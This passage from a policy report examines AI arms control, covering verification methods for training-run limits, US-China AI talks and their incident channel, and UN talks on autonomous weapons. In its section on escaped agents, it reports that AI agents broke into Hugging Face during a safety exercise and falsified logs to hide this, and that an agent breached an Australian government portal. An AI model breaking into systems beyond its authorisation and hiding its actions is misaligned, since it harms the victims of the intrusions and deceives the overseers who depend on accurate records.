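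This is a good reason to study nuclear history, but little reason to copy nuclear treaties. A negotiator can learn from the failure of the Baruch Plan whether or not AI resembles uranium. A chip inventory modelled on uranium accounts works only if inspectors can find chips about as reliably as they find uranium, and chips give off no radiation. Hatz's selection of works also favours the analogy somewhat, because it excluded any that made no recommendations or did not look closely at a nuclear case. Critics who simply thought the comparison misleading were therefore less likely to be included.

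### Telling military AI from civilian AI

In the Perry World House and RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe use two questions to explain why AI falls into an arms-control "dead zone": whether outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and businesses use it.

Inspectors need closer access to detect violations when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike. If the technology is widespread, that access also reveals more secrets unrelated to the agreement. AI has both features, so it presents a severe form of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between detecting violations and protecting secrets.

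Military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier to tell apart over time. When the superpowers discussed a freeze on long-range missiles in 1964, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. The United States wanted to inspect both programmes, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s, the superpowers had put their missiles in underground silos to protect them from attack, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from open pads. American intelligence could now tell the two apart, and the United States stopped asking for inspections.

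Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and in the late 1970s the Soviet Union wanted a ban on such weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle.

Vaynman and Volpe assess AI as a whole, but its parts differ, as the last three rows show.

| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | How widely do people use it? | What inspection would involve |
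|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles since the 1970s | Yes, from silos and launch sites | Few uses | Satellites can do much of the work |
| Chemicals | Often not, because the same plants can serve both | Few military uses, very many civilian ones | Access to factories, with protection for trade secrets |
| AI chips | No, because the same chip serves both | Widely, but large training runs need thousands together | Inspectors can count chips but not see their purpose |
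| Trained models | No, because one model can do both kinds of work | Very widely | Inspectors would have to examine or test the model |
| Military AI software | Rarely, apart from the weapon that carries it | In more and more weapons | Inspectors might learn how the weapon fights |

Vaynman and Volpe reject an "IAEA for AI" on these grounds. An inspector in a nuclear power station learns little about a country's conventional forces, but one checking a general-purpose AI model might need to see its algorithms, its training data and the plans for using it. They also expect AI to blur distinctions that are clear today. For example, a warship without a crew needs no cabins or life support, so it could pass for a cargo ship.

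The remedy Vaynman and Volpe propose, watermarks or separate hardware for military AI, would work best among states that mostly comply. A state that cheats would leave the watermark out, so a system without one could still be military. Vaynman and Volpe accept that such a scheme is possible only if no state can keep a secret lead for long or gain much from one. A race to AGI may violate both conditions.

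### Limiting the size of training runs instead

An agreement could avoid having to tell military from civilian AI by banning every training run above a certain size, whatever its purpose. Inspectors would then need to know only whether a large run was under way. They would still be working in data centres full of commercial and military secrets, so AI's wide use would remain a problem for inspection.

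Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, look for ways to check compliance with such agreements without exposing secrets. They consider only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Inspectors must confirm that a state's declared work is what the state claims, and that the state is not hiding other work in known or secret data centres.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers many of the same methods. Together, the two studies describe how ready the main verification methods were between late 2024 and mid-2025.

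| Method | How it works | Readiness | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras | Could start at once if states allowed it | Smuggled or undeclared chips |
| Chips that report their location | Each chip answers signals from servers around the world | Needs more secure chips | Someone extracts a chip's secret key and fakes its answers |
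| Power readings | Sensors show how hard the chips are working | Unsolved technical problems | A state disguises training as permitted work |
| Inspection with restricted connections | Inspectors limit how much data can pass between groups of chips | Probably needs only small changes to existing technology | Training methods that need less communication |
| Checks on training records | Inspectors repeat parts of a declared run and compare the results | Needs a secure data centre that both sides trust | Fake code and data that pass the test |
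| Hardware that reports on its work | The chip, or a processor beside it, records what the chip computes | Some features are common, but a determined state could probably get round them | Tampering, or a weakness that the supplier has hidden |

A chip's response time can show roughly where the chip is, because no signal travels faster than light. If a chip responds to a server within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometres of that server, and responses to several servers narrow down the area.

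Inspectors would combine methods to account for a data centre's working time. A centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors cannot account for 5% of that time, the owner has 360,000 spare chip-hours a month and would need more than eight months to hide a forbidden run of 3 million chip-hours. With 100,000 chips and the same 5% gap, the owner could hide the run in 25 days. Inspection methods therefore have to become more precise as data centres grow.

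Scher and Thiergart see particular promise in restricting the connections between groups of chips. When developers train a model across many chips, the chips must keep sharing their adjustments to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. For a model with 100 billion parameters, that could mean sharing 200 gigabytes at each step. Answering users' questions requires sending far less data, since even 100,000 words a second come to less than a megabyte. A connection that carried one megabyte a second could handle those answers but would take more than two days to carry one set of adjustments.

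Whistleblowers, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work need no new technology, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If each insider has a 1% chance of reporting a secret project in a given year, a project with 200 insiders has an 87% chance of being exposed that year, and one with 20 has an 18% chance.

Baker and colleagues argue that several largely independent methods of detecting violations could make up for one another's weaknesses. If six such methods each had a 40% chance of catching a violation, at least one would succeed about 95% of the time. But a government planning to cheat would try to defeat them all together, so the real chance would probably be lower. Scher and Thiergart add that physical access can often replace missing technology. But rivals are likely to resist such access most.

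*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that if inspectors could not confirm that chips were doing permitted work, the owner would have to shut them down, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. A shutdown is much easier to verify than permitted work, but a government would have to trust that its rivals were not using the rule to hold back its industry.

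In 2026 inspectors still had no agreed test for whether an AI system was dangerous. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare this problem with one under the INF Treaty. Inspectors had to distinguish a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one, the SS-25, that looked the same from outside, and they did so by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Researchers who study the inner workings of AI models cannot yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept. The size of a training run is easier to measure but is only a rough guide to danger.

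Leklem and Maheshwari propose a monitoring network for AI that would track power grids, chip exports and the use of cloud computing. Unusual activity would automatically trigger an inspection, so no government would have to accuse another. That would address the reluctance that left the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections unused, but false alarms could be a serious problem. If the network checked 1,000 data centres every week and one check in a thousand raised a false alarm, it would lead to about 52 needless inspections a year.

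### What a chip count would miss

A finished AI model is a file that a thief could carry on a pocket-sized drive. One with 500 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes. A developer who publishes a model cannot recall the copies, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Nuclear technology has no close equivalent, because a country that receives a bomb design still has to obtain the uranium or plutonium.

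A cap on the size of training runs would also weaken over time, because better methods would get the same result from smaller runs. Scher and Thiergart think that agreements may eventually have to cover the use of models and post-training, the further training that refines a model. They also warn that a cheat could spread a large run over several data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each. Inspectors might then have to watch fairly small centres too.

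Battlefield software is probably the hardest to limit. It may run on a drone's own computer, and a software update can change what the drone does. Inspectors who read the code might learn how to defeat the weapon. States could instead agree on rules of conduct, such as keeping humans involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons. These rules require less inspection, but other states might discover a violation only after it has caused damage.

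### Whether AI arms control is a "category error"

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, reject the whole approach. They call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap. In their view AI is a general-purpose capability, and countries compete over what goes into it, such as chips, factories, talent and energy. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon without any change that an inspector could see. (They disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument.)

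Dodge and Hochberg also argue that American law would make US companies obey an agreement, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that its own side did not. Instead of an agreement, they want the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chips, manufacturing tools, cloud access and expertise.

The "category error" argument is strong for finished models but weaker for chips. Dodge and Hochberg write that computing time cannot be inspected or capped, yet their policy depends on controlling chips, including those already in circulation. They acknowledge that some chips get past current controls. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. If governments cannot track chips well enough for a treaty, they will also struggle to enforce export controls. The two policies could also support each other. Scher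 and Thiergart point out that export controls that concentrate chips in fewer countries leave fewer governments to bring into an agreement.

The worry about unequal compliance would remain even if inspectors could count every chip, because a government might ignore what they found. Inspections under the INF Treaty and START did help rivals with very different political systems check each other, but those inspections covered missiles rather than chips. Mauricio Baker, who led the 2025 study of verification methods, argued in 2023 that AI could become about as manageable as the nuclear cases inspectors have handled successfully. That would require governments to focus on chips and prepare verification methods in advance.

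Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, agree with the critics that AI fits poorly with treaties that define, limit and monitor capabilities. They conclude that restraint should begin earlier, when laboratories design their models and decide whether and how to release them. In April 2026 their employer, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, brought more than 100 experts from governments, universities and AI firms to Pacific Grove, California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. The organisers later published seven principles, including one that developers must help to govern risks before they materialise. The principles concern nuclear and biological dangers, so they would not by themselves restrain a race to AGI.

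Developers' decisions about releasing a model can matter a great deal. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and it gave a selected group of defenders access to the model. Dodge and Hochberg object that this only delayed the danger. ARI, an American policy group, sees a similar limit to safety cases, in which developers present evidence that a model is safe. It argues that safety cases can constrain a developer's decision to release a model but cannot stop the spread of research that bypasses developers.

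### Private firms and the pace of change

Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. A laboratory can adopt a safeguard faster than governments can ratify a treaty, but it cannot make its competitors do the same. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's view that a meaningful pause would require several leading laboratories in more than one country. Rival governments could require their laboratories to pause, but each would then depend on the other to make its companies comply.

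Some companies have started doing work that governments once mostly did. Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, describes Anthropic's advertisement for a policy manager on chemical weapons and explosives, and complains that AI companies do not answer to the existing treaty bodies. Vaynman and Volpe expect companies to join a governance scheme if it brings them better-paid government contracts, market access or help with compliance costs. The chemical manufacturers that supported the Chemical Weapons Convention had little to lose, but AI companies would have to accept limits on their most valuable products.

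An AI inspectorate would also compete with these companies for staff. Leklem and Maheshwari put the pay of IAEA and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year. Senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection rules have changed little since 1997, because chemical weapons have not fundamentally changed. Leklem and Maheshwari estimate that AI capabilities change on a cycle of 6 to 24 months. Negotiators spent six years on the failed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, long enough for 3 to 12 of these cycles. An AI agreement would therefore need a quick way to revise its limits, such as the Montreal Protocol's two-thirds vote. But the United States and China might each refuse to let other countries tighten the limits on its AI without its consent.

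## The record of AI diplomacy from 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and late 2026, the United States and China talked about AI, endorsed a few shared principles and agreed to warn each other of serious incidents. Neither accepted a limit on the AI systems it may build. They also joined other governments at a series of summits, all of which ended in voluntary statements. (The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation, opened a binding AI treaty for signature in 2024, but China has not signed it and it lets governments exempt national security.)

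### Summits and signatories

One series of summits dealt with AI in general and another with its military use.

| Summit | United States | China | What the signatories accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague (military), February 2023 | Signed | Signed | A general call to use military AI responsibly |
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | The most capable AI could cause catastrophic harm, and governments should study the danger together |
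| Seoul, May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | Governments should work out when an AI system's risks become severe |
| Seoul (military), September 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | A more detailed plan, including human control over the use of nuclear weapons |
| Paris, February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed | AI should be inclusive, safe and sustainable |
| A Coruña, Spain (military), February 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Twenty principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons |
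| New Delhi, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Voluntary work on wider access to AI and on making it trustworthy |

None of these statements created inspections or penalties. The general summits count as dialogue on the ladder of cooperation, because the signatories mostly agreed on concerns and aims. The military statements come closer to shared norms, since they describe how armed forces should behave.

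The Bletchley Declaration, signed by 28 countries and the European Union, led to some lasting work. Britain commissioned a scientific report on AI risks, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and advised by experts from about 30 countries, including China. Full editions came out in 2025 and 2026. In Seoul, 27 countries and the European Union made a more ambitious promise to identify thresholds at which an AI system's risks would become severe, but the next summit, in Paris, adopted none. Such thresholds would have given negotiators a starting point for a limit. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, cooperation worked because players knew the threshold.

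About 60 countries signed the Paris statement, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government said the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry. President Trump had taken office three weeks earlier, so the change of leadership probably explains much of the American reversal. A year later, however, his government joined China and more than 80 other countries in endorsing the New Delhi declaration, which was even less demanding.

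The military AI summits lost the support of both the United States and China as the texts became more detailed. In A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, including Britain, France and Germany. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments were in a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries did. His explanation fits the pattern well, but three summits are too few to separate the effect of more demanding texts from that of a new American president.

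### Geneva and Lima, 2024

In November 2023 President Biden and President Xi agreed that their officials would talk about AI. The officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American side raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese side objected to American technology restrictions. They issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office in January 2025. Letting the talks lapse did not break any rule, because the two governments had promised only to talk.

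A narrower promise, made in Lima on 16 November 2024, has lasted longer. Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This shared norm has no legal force and no inspections. Two months earlier in Seoul, China had declined to sign a longer multilateral statement containing much the same principle, so it may have found the commitment easier to make to a single rival. The Lima statement required nothing new of the United States, which had already made the same promise with Britain and France in 2022.

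Neither government is known to have disavowed the Lima statement. Restraint is easy because few leaders would want software to take the decision to use nuclear weapons from them, so T in the payoff table is barely above C, if at all. An outsider would also struggle to detect a violation, because it would involve software and procedures inside a command system.

### How the two governments returned to the subject in 2026

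Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and in Washington in September. Together, the two meetings produced an agreement to improve communication about AI risks, according to The Straits Times. Just before the Washington summit, trade officials from the two countries held what China's commerce ministry called the first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). At those talks, the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

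The summit produced two commitments, which the governments described in different words. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a channel for "SI incidents". *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, described the same two arrangements but called the subject artificial intelligence.

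According to Berkowitz, the White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term. China's foreign ministry did not confirm this, saying only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint.

The difference in terms may be only diplomatic courtesy, since both accounts cover the same activities. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, which is much broader than researchers' usual meaning. The two governments can leave the term vague while they are only talking, but if they ever wrote a binding agreement, a state that wanted to avoid reporting an accident could claim that an ordinary AI agent was not "super intelligence".

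On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in charge of them, and said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). An exchange on testing could be useful because verifying a limit based on what systems can do would require an agreed test for danger, which inspectors still lack.

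Trump and Xi then met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne, Bessent afterwards described their principle on military AI in several ways in a single interview. He said that humans would take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI would not act autonomously in "major military actions", and that no major military operation would start without human involvement. A drone that chose its own target during a battle would violate the first version but might comply with the third.

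The Chinese account was more general. Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), but his reported remark did not mention weapons. In Bessent's account the Shenzhen principle is a shared norm, but the two governments have not yet shown that they agree on what it means.

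It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, had reported that it was likely to happen around or during the Shenzhen summit. The leaders discussed AI there, but there is no public report of a separate session by officials. The officials may have met privately, or both governments may count the leaders' conversation as the round.

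Other US-China meetings that month were public. Defence officials discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and naval officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to review rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The two trade ministries' new Board of Trade also held its first meeting, by video. Because these meetings were public, the lack of any report of an AI session suggests that it was delayed or very informal, but this is weak evidence.

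### Why escaped agents gave both sides a reason to talk

The September agreement followed a summer in which AI agents, systems that act on a computer with little supervision, broke into other organisations' networks. According to VOA, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

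China has an interest in hearing about such accidents, because an American agent could target a Chinese network next. So does the United States, since Bessent alleges that "dangerous" Chinese models have played a part in cyberattacks. Each government would want to know whether an intrusion was an accident before deciding how to respond. The same uncertainty was central to RAND's crisis exercises.

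These incidents changed the incentives for a warning system more than for a limit. A government gains from learning about the other side's accidents even if both keep building more powerful systems. It might also conclude from such accidents that it needs better AI for cyberdefence, which was Bessent's argument for keeping the American lead.

### What the incident channel still needs

The White House has not defined an incident. Public statements also do not say who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Cold War hotline needed only a link between two governments. An AI channel also needs companies to tell their own government what has happened. Experts who spoke to VOA described most of what is missing:

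- A reporting duty at home. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first have to require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Even an honest company may be slow to realise what has happened. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack says it found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, a week after the attack ended.
- A threshold. Triolo suggested alerts when an agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a hospital shutdown. Triolo's rule would cover the Hugging Face attack, while Chan's might not. Neither would clearly cover the breach in Australia, because the victim was in a third country.
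- A contact point. Triolo thought the channel would need its own technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutions. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.
- Protection for sensitive information. An alert may reveal which defences failed, or how an agent got through them. The channel's durability would depend on how both sides handled such details, Triolo said.

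The last point is a small example of the trade-off between transparency and security. If a company reported that its agent had used an unknown flaw in common software, the rival could repair its own systems or use the flaw to attack others. A government that feared this might send an alert too vague to be useful.

Weak reporting at home would also make a government's silence ambiguous. Suppose an American AI system attacks a Chinese network, and Beijing considers an accident and a deliberate operation equally likely. If Washington reported every accident and disguised one in five deliberate attacks as accidents, an alert from Washington would raise the probability of an accident to 83%, and silence would mean that the attack was deliberate. But if American companies missed or concealed 40% of accidents, a third of the attacks followed by silence would be accidents. If Beijing took silence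 as proof that an attack was deliberate, it could then retaliate for an accident.

A channel also doesn't guarantee an answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. China had also suspended the naval talks in August 2022 over the US House speaker's visit to Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024. The AI channel could fail in the same way over a dispute unrelated to AI, although a suspended channel can recover, as the naval talks did.

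### Chip controls and the contest for leadership

The United States first restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, a year before the Bletchley Park summit, and has kept the controls in place throughout the diplomacy that followed. In November 2026 the best Nvidia chip that China could buy under licence was the H200, which Bessent called second-tier. He said Chinese buyers had ordered few of them, as China tries to build its own supply.

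Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its export rules again to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. Shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence, though companies based in the United States are exempt, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule took effect on the day of the meeting.

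China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. One strong option was to let its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States expire as scheduled later that month, which would bring the ban back into force. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* described Xi's warmth towards Trump as an attempt to slow the dispute. The Chinese government still promised more cooperation on AI after the meeting, so the new rule did not end the talks.

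Chip controls strain cooperation more lastingly because they change what each side expects from a limit. American officials may see the controls as a way to keep a dangerous rival behind, while Chinese officials may see them as evidence that their opponent is trying to win while talking about shared risks. If the controls work, they enlarge the American lead, which could make Washington less willing to sign a limit, as in Aarne and Petrie's model. If they fail, or push China to build its own chips, Washington loses some of what it could offer in exchange for Chinese restraint.

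The AI talks also depend on trade diplomacy, because they began within the trade consultations. The two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw the chip rules, an unfinished tariff deal and politics in Washington as threats to the improvement in relations. Officials could keep the incident channel open if the truce collapsed, but only by separating it from the trade talks beforehand.

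American policy leaves little room for anything stronger. When Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. According to Stan, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

### Autonomous weapons at the UN

The longest-running talks on limiting a use of AI concern autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts particularly cruel or indiscriminate weapons, have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted states to reach a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

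In September, opposition from the United States and Russia was already casting doubt on the outcome of the autonomous weapons talks (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). In October, 163 states supported a UN General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations. Campaigners wanted the convention's review conference in November to give negotiators one year to write a new protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations.

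The conference ended early on 21 November, two days after the Shenzhen summit, with a weaker result. Løvold, who favours a treaty, reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years. A group of government experts will recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement". The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

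Reports differ on how far the United States was to blame. The Swiss broadcaster RTS, cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, grouped it with Russia as an opponent of binding rules. According to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, diplomats quoted by the Guardian blamed deliberate Russian obstruction and said American delegates had looked for a compromise. The American delegation pointed out that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of such weapons that same week, but it would not commit to a treaty, evidently preferring a principle that the United States could interpret for itself.

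China said it supported a new protocol or was open to one. It may have been sincere, but it also risked little by saying so while Russia was likely to block the negotiations. China has previously favoured a very narrow definition of the weapons a ban would cover.

Any limit is hard to adopt under the convention because all 128 members must accept it. Even if each member were 99% likely to agree, and they decided independently, the chance of consensus would be only 28%. States that want a ban could write a treaty elsewhere, as states did for cluster munitions in 2008. Russia would probably stay out, and the United States might too, which would leave the treaty without some of the armed forces its supporters most want to restrain.

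The Geneva process remains at dialogue for now. States failed to start negotiating a binding protocol, mainly because some military powers did not want to limit their options. Even a binding protocol would count only as a shared norm on the ladder unless it included inspections, which would be difficult for weapons whose autonomy lies in their software.

### A first step, or as much as the rivalry will bear

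Experts disagree about where the US-China talks could lead. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, argued that the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can accommodate. He thought the American lead makes cooperation harder because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Sisson did not expect a breakthrough either, but she thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones.

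The record partly supports both views. The Geneva talks lapsed after one meeting, but the two governments returned to the subject under a new American president, added an incident channel and, according to Bessent, extended the Lima principle beyond nuclear weapons. These steps are on the lower part of the ladder and have required little sacrifice from either government. Neither has publicly offered the other a limit on training or chips. McGuire's reading fits this record somewhat better, although it may be too early to tell whether further steps will follow.

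None of these AI agreements is known to have failed because someone cheated. This is only weak evidence that they are durable, because they forbid so little that there is hardly anything to gain by cheating. Leadership changes and disputes over other subjects have done more visible damage.

Three years is also a short record. A norm with a 10% chance of collapse each year would have a 73% chance of surviving three years, and the Lima statement is only two years old. In 1949, three years after the Baruch Plan, the United States and the Soviet Union had no nuclear agreement, and an observer could reasonably have concluded that they would never reach one. They agreed on their first limit 14 years later. The AI record could likewise make observers too pessimistic, or it could make them too optimistic if the friendlier relations of 2026 depend on two presidents who get on well.
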